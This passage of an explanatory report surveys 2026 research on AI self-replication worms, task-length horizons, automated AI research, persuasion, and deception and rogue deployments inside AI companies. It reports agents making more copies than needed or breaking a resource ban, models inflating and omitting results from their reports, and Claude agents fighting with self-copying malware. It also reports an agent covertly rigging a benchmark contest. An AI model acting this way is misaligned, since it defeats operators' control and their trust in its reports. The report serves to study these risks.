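More worryingly, the worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended. Three of the machines had such flaws, and the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts using published information about them. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for weeks or months, yet they still infected many machines that lacked it. A worm that can exploit flaws within days of disclosure would leave owners much less time to patch them.

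Most of the 20 copies were not independent, however, because only five of the 33 machines represented computers powerful enough to run a model. Agents on the others would have to send their questions to one of those five. To save hardware, every agent in the main runs instead used a shared group of chips that the researchers provided. This probably made the worm look faster than it would be if it had to start with one captured computer. Guan and colleagues tested copying the model itself separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

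The researchers' scaffolding also supplied technical knowledge that the small model lacked and handled much of the routine work of installing copies. They argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by giving them too little support of this kind. They may be right, and a capable criminal could provide similar support. But because the model relied on this help, the experiment is better evidence about a worm that someone builds on purpose than about a small model that starts copying itself on its own.

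### Cheap devices and a disputed warning

In Anthropic's October 2026 study, researchers used much weaker hardware, running a Gemma model across 15 television boxes, and tested whether agents could spread between simulated devices. Based on these experiments, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to spread across household devices. Such a system would have no central off switch, though it might take days to double in number.

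Researchers tested several steps of self-replication separately. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, an agent left notes for its successors about what had gone wrong. The success rate on the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model's weights never changed, so a population of copies might improve at spreading just by passing on written advice.

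华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, adds that giving the small model a much stronger one to consult made no difference. When something went badly wrong, the small model couldn't work out what to ask. If this holds more widely, stolen or rented access to a much stronger model may help a weak agent less than one might expect.

The full sequence took place on eight simulated devices, one of which started with the worm. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

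GLM-5.2, however, installed a separate model with 8 billion weights rather than copying itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on another server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Shutting down that server would have stopped the worm. The experiment therefore lacked what would make such a worm hard to stop, a model that can both run on the devices and direct the spread. The warning depends on a future small model being able to do both. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but they call this a rough estimate.

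Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, thought the experiments didn't support the warning at all. Nolan reports that he considered the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, while the business professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

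Kurtzer's complaint about instructions isn't strong, because a capability test has to tell the agent what to do. Studies of propensity, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), instead examine how agents behave under threat of termination. His point about passwords is much better, and the researchers treat their success rate as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. He is also right that no system in the study made a working copy of both itself and the model directing it. The study did establish that an AI model can carry the process from one device to the next when access is easy, but the rest of the warning is a forecast.

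Recent results give the forecast some support. In the Palisade tests, one Qwen model with 35 billion weights never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did in 13 per cent of runs. The success rate of GPT models rose from zero to 33 per cent within four months. Models that can complete most of the steps may need only a modest improvement to complete all of them, so success on the whole task can appear suddenly. But a model that reached GLM-5.2's level would have done so on a test whose devices were left open to attack, and it might still fail against secured devices.

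Even a successful worm of this kind would also generate text slowly. The 15 television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-token email would take about 13 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers estimate that a botnet of 2 million such devices, about the size of a real one called Kimwolf, could run roughly 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to that of only about 40 data-centre chips. Such a system would be extremely resilient, but it would have less computing power than a small company can rent.

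It would also give defenders some time. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, going from one to 2 million would take about nine weeks, whereas WannaCry's infections doubled every 1.2 hours. The three-day doubling time is an estimate that these experiments couldn't check, because their network is full after only three doublings, from one device to eight.

### What the tests leave out

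The studies of the full process differ in which steps the AI systems had to carry out themselves.

| Test | Broke into protected machines | Copied the model directing the work | Copies made further copies | Faced active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, main test | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen models | Yes, weakly protected | Yes | Yes | No |
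| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, closed models | Yes, weakly protected | No | No | No |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Yes, weakly protected | No | Yes | No |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | No | No | Yes | No |

All 33 machines in the network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Real networks are usually better protected, though seldom perfectly. If only one machine in 20 had had such a flaw, the worm would have found one or two victims instead of 23. It might also have spent most of its week probing machines it couldn't enter, and security teams look for that kind of activity.

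No one in any of these experiments tried to remove the copies, so the removal rate d was zero and the results can't provide a reproduction number for the real world. The Palisade team points out that making a copy takes under an hour, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. At that rate of detection, the entire seven-day worm experiment could have finished before anyone noticed. But the ten-day figure comes from intruders who were mostly trying to stay hidden. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes of weights and keeps a set of expensive chips busy may attract attention sooner, unless it is inside a company that moves large models every day.

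Survival over months is even further from what the tests cover. Copies can be lost when owners restart, update or sell their computers, or when cloud customers notice unexpected bills. If a copy had, hypothetically, a 95 per cent chance of surviving each day, it would have only about a 21 per cent chance of surviving a month. A system could therefore look secure in a week-long experiment and still need to replace most of its copies every month. RepliBench does include tasks on keeping access to computers and obtaining money, but as separate exercises rather than as part of a long effort to survive against a defender.

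Some omissions make the systems look weaker than they might be. Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided improvements that would have helped their worm hide. The Palisade team didn't train any model for replication or adapt its scaffolding to particular models, and the newest model it tested dates from March 2026. A determined attacker could therefore do better or worse than the reported success rates. The rates are more reliable for comparing models on the same test, because the same omissions apply to every model.

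Once running, the copies also didn't have to do anything beyond spreading further, such as make money, deceive anyone, damage anything or coordinate on another goal. If a worm occupies 62 per cent of a network, even a crude instruction to delete files could be disastrous. Gaining lasting influence would be harder. A test that required the copies to run a profitable business, or to keep a fraud going for months, would measure their planning as well as their ability to spread.

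## What tests of planning, research and persuasion measure and have found

Planning is harder to score than self-replication, where a copy is either running at the end of the test or it isn't. No single test measures planning, so evaluators test abilities that superior planning would require, such as finishing long tasks, doing research, telling good ideas from bad ones, persuading people and concealing an aim. Models do very well on some of these tests and surprisingly badly on others.

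### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how hard a task an AI agent can complete without help. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

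METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating success to length. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

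p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 1 (an invented value). The model would then complete 99 per cent of tasks that take about seven minutes, 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But rare failures may matter most in a long plan, such as hiding a fraud for a year, which requires avoiding serious mistakes every day.

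A 50 per cent success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The table uses rounded figures from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

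| Year | Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The last figure is 1,440 times the first, or about ten and a half doublings in three to four years. This fits the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

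When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The rest of the update's title says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

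The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that excluding the tasks anyone can look up, about 15 per cent of the total, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent. That would reduce 12 hours to about seven, although the high scores responsible for the difference seem legitimate. METR also suspected that errors in the human completion times had inflated the best models' horizons. It thought that justified a cut of roughly 30 per cent, but couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60 per cent.

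The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

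A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that easier range. Later gains were harder to achieve and are more impressive than the multiples suggest.

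### What a long task leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which a computer can usually check. The people METR times on them know as little about the background as a new employee would. Most work isn't like this, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

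Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the forecast horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast horizons were projected from a general index of capability, not measured by METR, and the companies were scoring different work. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable tasks. The comparison is therefore a stronger objection to treating the chart as a forecast for every kind of work than to the chart itself.

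For the planning account, the choice of tasks matters more than these disputes about precision. A campaign to change a law might take two years but only 200 hours of work. The planner would spend most of the two years waiting for other people to act and then adjusting to what they did. A 200-hour programming task doesn't involve waiting for other people or adjusting to their reactions. A high time horizon shows that a model can keep a complicated job on course and recover from its own errors, which a superior planner would need to do. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would cope with people who object to the job.

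METR's measure distinguishes a long task from a collection of short ones. 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what the last one revealed. Adding copies of a model helps least with this kind of work, such as repairing a complex program in which every fix exposes another fault.

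### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

An AI model that can do research could help to build its successor, which could start the loop that Good described. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether this loop had begun at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing, including data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

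The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, which may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

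METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

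The estimate is slightly more credible because METR wasn't confirming its own expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats capability as the product of the computing used in training and the efficiency of the software. Suppose that better software normally supplies a share φ of progress and that computing keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall pace, software then has to improve

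1 + 1/φ

times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a share between two-thirds and a half. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Cotra's simple model assumes that progress in software depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so its rate is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour increases, a two- to threefold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much of it. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold, as though each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. The two figures may agree by chance, because people are poor judges of how much a tool has sped them up, and a different assumption about labour and computing would change Cotra's figure a great deal.

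Anthropic's progress may also have sped up in late 2025 because the company got the benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier, which would give AI a much smaller role in the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025.

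This would fit METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. A further rise in speed would be evidence for the feedback loop, since a one-time improvement in training shouldn't keep making progress faster. If the pace stayed the same, either explanation could still be right, because AI might have to contribute more each year just to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

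### What happened when models worked alone

A month before METR published its assessment, Epoch AI reported that two leading models couldn't do a complete piece of AI research by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

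OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 35 per cent on a more generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the small improvement seems to have come from copying existing work. Owen and Bye found that the technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement, although the model reported one.

Newer models did better but still did not solve the task, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human technique, though it never mentioned that technique. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and abandoned it after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's failure also looks like poor judgement, since it gave up on an approach that was known to work.

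Models this limited could still have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, because there they worked with people. METR was studying that combination, while Epoch AI was studying AI working alone. Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours, of which a person spends 10 choosing what to try and judging the results, and 90 writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the 90 hours to 5, the project takes 15 hours and goes almost seven times as fast. The same AI might never finish the project alone, because nobody would be choosing what to try or judging the results.

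An experiment with one of the same models supports this explanation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in only about 4.4 hours, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Fable 5 could therefore speed up human researchers in one study and produce no improvement on its own in another. The pilot covered a single task, on which success could be measured by how fast the program ran. Anthropic's staff also had unreleased models, which may have been better than either model Epoch AI tested first.

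A July 2026 study divided the work in a similar way. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' account of the study, argues that most evidence of progress towards automated research comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

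Three research questions, one from Epoch AI and two from this study, are a very small sample, but the results are consistent with METR's view of a stronger model. In a text for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit that text, though METR approved the final version.

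For now, the research loop still depends on people, who could slow it down provided they can tell when the research is going in a direction they don't want.

### Judging which ideas are good

Planning requires choosing between plans before their outcomes are known. TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), measures a narrow version of this skill. It presents a model with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compares its choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time. The estimate for humans was 77 per cent, so the experts' choices are themselves open to dispute.

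Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average. With only 92 pairs, each counted once, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 runs out of 20. The best model was at the edge of that range. In November Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly below it, which probably doesn't mean that it prefers bad ideas. The results suggest that a year of great progress in mathematics and programming brought no visible improvement on this test.

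Newsroom America describes two other tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

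The usual explanation is that developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. Political and business strategy also give slow and ambiguous feedback, so models may be weaker at them than their results in mathematics suggest. The tests don't establish this, however, since someone with poor judgment about safety research can still know very well what a finance director wants to hear.

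A low score on a test like TASTE could also come from a system that plans better than any expert, because these tests measure agreement with experts and such a system would sometimes disagree with them and be right. Evaluators could distinguish this from ordinary error only by waiting to see which proposals worked. Current scores are so close to chance that error is a much better explanation, but that may change.

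### Open and covert persuasion

Models are already better at persuasion than some of the best human specialists. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

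The donations are the more useful result for judging influence, because people gave up their own money instead of just changing a survey answer. But a system three times as good as a canvasser could still fail with most of the people it approached, because most people turn canvassers down. Giving to a charity is also a small, respectable act that someone can complete in a few minutes, while handing over control of a company's research budget involves more people and more reasons to refuse.

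Covert persuasion has been far less effective than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people, described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to change their mind. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

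The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. An argument disguised as ordinary help may also need to be mild. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the popular fear that an assistant could gradually reshape its users' politics through hints they never notice. A 1-point shift could still matter in a close election if a chatbot with many millions of users produced it.

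The experiment is weaker evidence against the trusted adviser in the planning account, because it compared hidden arguments with open ones and the adviser doesn't need to hide that it is making an argument. A model seeking a second data centre can openly recommend one, give excellent reasons and conceal only its motive. Its argument might work as well as any other open argument until somebody discovered the motive.

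Neither study shows how well persuasion works against organised opposition over a long period. Managers who heard a recommendation from their company's AI might also hear from auditors, competitors and a suspicious board member, and would have months to change their minds. The eight-week experiment is the closest this research comes to a long campaign, but the researchers chose its goal and method. The chatbot didn't have to work out whom to persuade first or what to do once they agreed.

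### Deception and rogue deployments

Concealing a motive for months would be strategic deception, which is deception that serves a longer plan. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. In rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading.

Models also mislead people in ways that require little planning. In Epoch AI's research test, both original models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their records show they recognised this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much confusion. Owen and Bye discovered it by checking the work, which suggests that neither model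 took much care to hide its conduct.

A model that misleads a grader about one experiment shows that training can produce systems that favor a good score over an honest report. Behaving well for a year in order to gain power later would also require an aim that lasted across tasks and the ability to pass up smaller gains. A reassuring test result is hard to interpret because a model good enough at strategic deception would also pass. That is unlikely for a weak model but becomes harder to dismiss as models improve.

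METR examined the danger more directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. This was a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies cooperated, and METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the models were used. It examined what the agents could do, what they were inclined to do, and how well the companies watched them, all of which would have to go wrong together for the danger to arise.

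The report's main concern is a rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. "Plausibly" means that METR couldn't rule this out, and METR didn't report that any agent had done it.

Starting a rogue deployment is also much easier than sustaining one. A few agents might run unnoticed for an afternoon on unmonitored computing power. To last for months, they would have to keep getting computing power despite audits and employees' questions about how the machines were being used, and recover after someone found part of the operation. A minimal deployment that lasted only until the next routine check would not give its agents runaway influence.

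METR's conclusion applies to the models and safeguards of February and March, and developers have since released several stronger models. The report still comes closer than the other studies to joining the two accounts of runaway influence, because a rogue deployment requires both extra running agents, as in the copying account, and enough planning to keep people from noticing them.

### Plans that meet resistance

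None of these tests measures whether one system can carry out a long plan while people try to stop it. METR's programming tasks are long, but nobody works against the model. The persuasion studies involve real people, but they were not organised to defend anything. In the research tests, the main obstacle is the difficulty of the problem. A model could do well on all of these tests and still fail as soon as a determined opponent changed the situation.

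An AI system could also do badly on several of these tests and still gain influence. Human politicians gain power without knowing how to write software, and many would score poorly on a test of research taste. They rely on allies and on knowing when to wait. An AI system with mediocre judgement might do well if its opponents were divided, or if it could consult many human experts who believed they were only using it as a tool.

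A direct test would give a system a goal that a group of capable people had good reason to block. Both sides would need several months, real information and the freedom to change their methods. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment, because one victory might be luck. They would also need to compare the system with human planners who had the same resources, to see whether it did better. Six months per trial would be too slow for companies that release a new model every few weeks.

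A realistic version of such a test would be dangerous. If the people in the test knew the system was their opponent, they would be far more suspicious of it than a company is of software it bought to help with its budget. If they didn't know, the researchers would be deceiving them for months about something that affected their work. Researchers could use simulated organisations instead, but the simulated people would probably be language models, and a plan that fooled them might not fool an experienced regulator.

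A developer may therefore know that its model can complete a 12-hour programming task half the time and raise more money than a professional canvasser, but still have to guess whether the model could get a reluctant board to approve a second data centre.

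## Where the two kinds of test disagree, and what the incidents of 2026 add

A model that can't copy itself or finish a long task probably isn't close to runaway influence by either route, and a model that does both very well needs watching whichever account is right. Developers face a harder decision when a model does well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Four hypothetical systems

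Suppose there are four AI models. The spreader is a small open-weight model that can set up working copies of itself on poorly protected machines but loses track of any job longer than an hour. The adviser plans better than the managers who consult it, but its weights can't leave its developer's servers. The all-rounder is good at both copying itself and planning. The clerk can do neither and is used to summarise documents.

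| System | Self-replication tests | Long-task and research tests | Persuasion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreader | Flag it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Adviser | Miss it, if it has to copy its own weights | Probably flag it | Probably flag it |
| All-rounder | Flag it | Flag it | Flag it |
| Clerk | Don't flag it | Don't flag it | Don't flag it |

A laboratory that ran only self-replication tests would judge the adviser safe, and it would miss the spreader if it ran only the other tests. Even with every test, the adviser might get through, because its skill could be knowing which manager to approach first, and no programming task measures that. The all-rounder should be the easiest to catch, unless it plans well enough to do badly on the tests on purpose.

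The clerk could still do harm if a criminal ran 10,000 copies of it to write fraudulent emails. The tests would correctly show that the clerk can't spread or plan, but the criminal would be doing both.

### Models that copy something else

Real models don't fit the table neatly. In Palisade Research's test, the closed models installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of themselves. An adviser with good technical skills could therefore pass such a test without being able to copy itself.

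That result would still be worth knowing, but it would reflect both the adviser's skill at installing the open model and the open model's own abilities. If the developer shut down the adviser, any copies of the open model would keep running with only their own abilities. They might be too weak to spread further, and they would certainly be worse at planning than the adviser.

The two kinds of test can also disagree because of a model's size. A very large model could copy itself easily in a laboratory that supplied suitable machines, but find hardly any such machines outside it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 685 billion weights, takes up about 1,370 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is 25 times as much as the Qwen model with 27 billion weights.

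The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is the closest real example of the spreader. It matched GPT-5.4 on Palisade's task, although GPT-5.4 is far stronger in general. Of the two, only Qwen copied its own weights, but anyone who ranked them by general ability would watch GPT-5.4 and ignore Qwen.

### How far replication follows general ability

That match is surprising because models usually get better at replication as they get better at other things. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers three sizes of Qwen2.5. These models come from the same developer and generation, so differences in training affect the comparison less than they would between models from different companies.

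| Qwen2.5 model | Self-replication | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Agent tasks (GAIA) | Short coding problems (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0% | 56.2% | 6.7% | 84.8% |
| 32 billion weights | 40% | 68.6% | 13.3% | 88.4% |
| 72 billion weights | 100% | 71.3% | 24.8% | 84.2% |

Between the two larger models, self-replication rose by 60 percentage points, while knowledge scores rose by less than three and scores on short coding problems fell. The score on GAIA, which tests whether a model can use tools to complete multi-step tasks, nearly doubled. This makes sense because setting up a copy also takes several steps. But with only three models, anything that increases with model size will seem to correlate with replication.

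GAIA scores stop tracking replication success once the replication test becomes too easy. The same laboratory later ran a different test in which adding a copy was a routine operation, and nine of the 13 model versions in its main results succeeded every time. Those nine had GAIA scores ranging from 8.5 to 60 per cent in the July report. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest GAIA score, at 61.2 per cent, but succeeded in only nine trials out of ten. An easy replication test can show that a model meets a fairly low minimum of ability, but not how far it exceeds that minimum.

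### Equal ability, unequal restraint

The later test measured propensity, on which the models differed far more. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service that was getting more requests than it could handle. The instructions didn't mention replication. An agent could reduce the load by starting more copies of itself, and two extra copies were enough. Over ten trials, the researchers recorded how often each agent made more copies than it needed.

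| Model | Trials in which it made a copy | Trials in which it made too many | Total copies in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 66 |

A test of capability alone would give all four the same score. Ten trials is a small sample, but the gap between Claude and Qwen2.5 is too wide to be chance. A model that showed no overuse in ten trials could still have a true rate of up to about 28 per cent, and one that showed overuse in all ten could have a true rate as low as about 72 per cent.

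GPT-4o and Qwen3 made the same number of copies on average, but Qwen3 made a few too many in most trials, while nearly all of GPT-4o's excess came from one trial that must have produced about 20. An operator might find GPT-4o's pattern worse, because a series of normal runs would give no warning of the bad one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, but "uncontrolled" is too strong. The copies ran on the operator's machines, where anyone in charge could have turned them off, and starting six copies when two would do is more wasteful than dangerous. Copies of the closed models can't have included the weights.

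An agent can also go wrong without making too many copies. In a variant of the test, the instructions forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with keeping the service running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and o4-mini made them in 20 per cent of trials, down from 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had seemed restrained in the original test, still made two copies in every trial, which was no more than the job needed but violated the ban.

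### Claude against Claude

Agents may also use copying as a weapon without being asked to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an August experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

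With every model tested, the agents quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasingly aggressive malware, some of which copied itself. Only the malware spread, so this wasn't replication of an AI system. A test in which an agent is told to copy its weights would not indicate whether it will release self-copying programs to win a dispute with another agent.

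People caused the conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions, but nobody told them to fight. Persistence seems to be the main reason they did. Each agent kept pursuing its assigned task when it would have been sensible to stop and ask which language the owner wanted.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. The agents agreed to a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, often after cleaning up their malware and apologising. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or didn't finish within the four-hour limit. Opus 4.6 did well on METR's long tasks but was among the worst at dealing with two opponents, so a test of planning did not reveal a weakness that would matter in almost any plan involving other people.

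Greater ability didn't reliably make the agents more peaceful. The most capable models often shut out their rivals before negotiating, and they could take forceful action sooner.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a contest to see whose version ran best. The agent writing in the programming language Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but on which Rust would probably win, and its reasoning included a reminder not to let the others notice. The others accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This is a small example of what the planning account describes, because the Rust agent gained control of the project through its opponents' consent, without needing copies of itself or, by that stage, malware. But the opponents were instances of the same model, and an experienced project manager might have questioned the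 choice of measurements.

### The attack on Hugging Face

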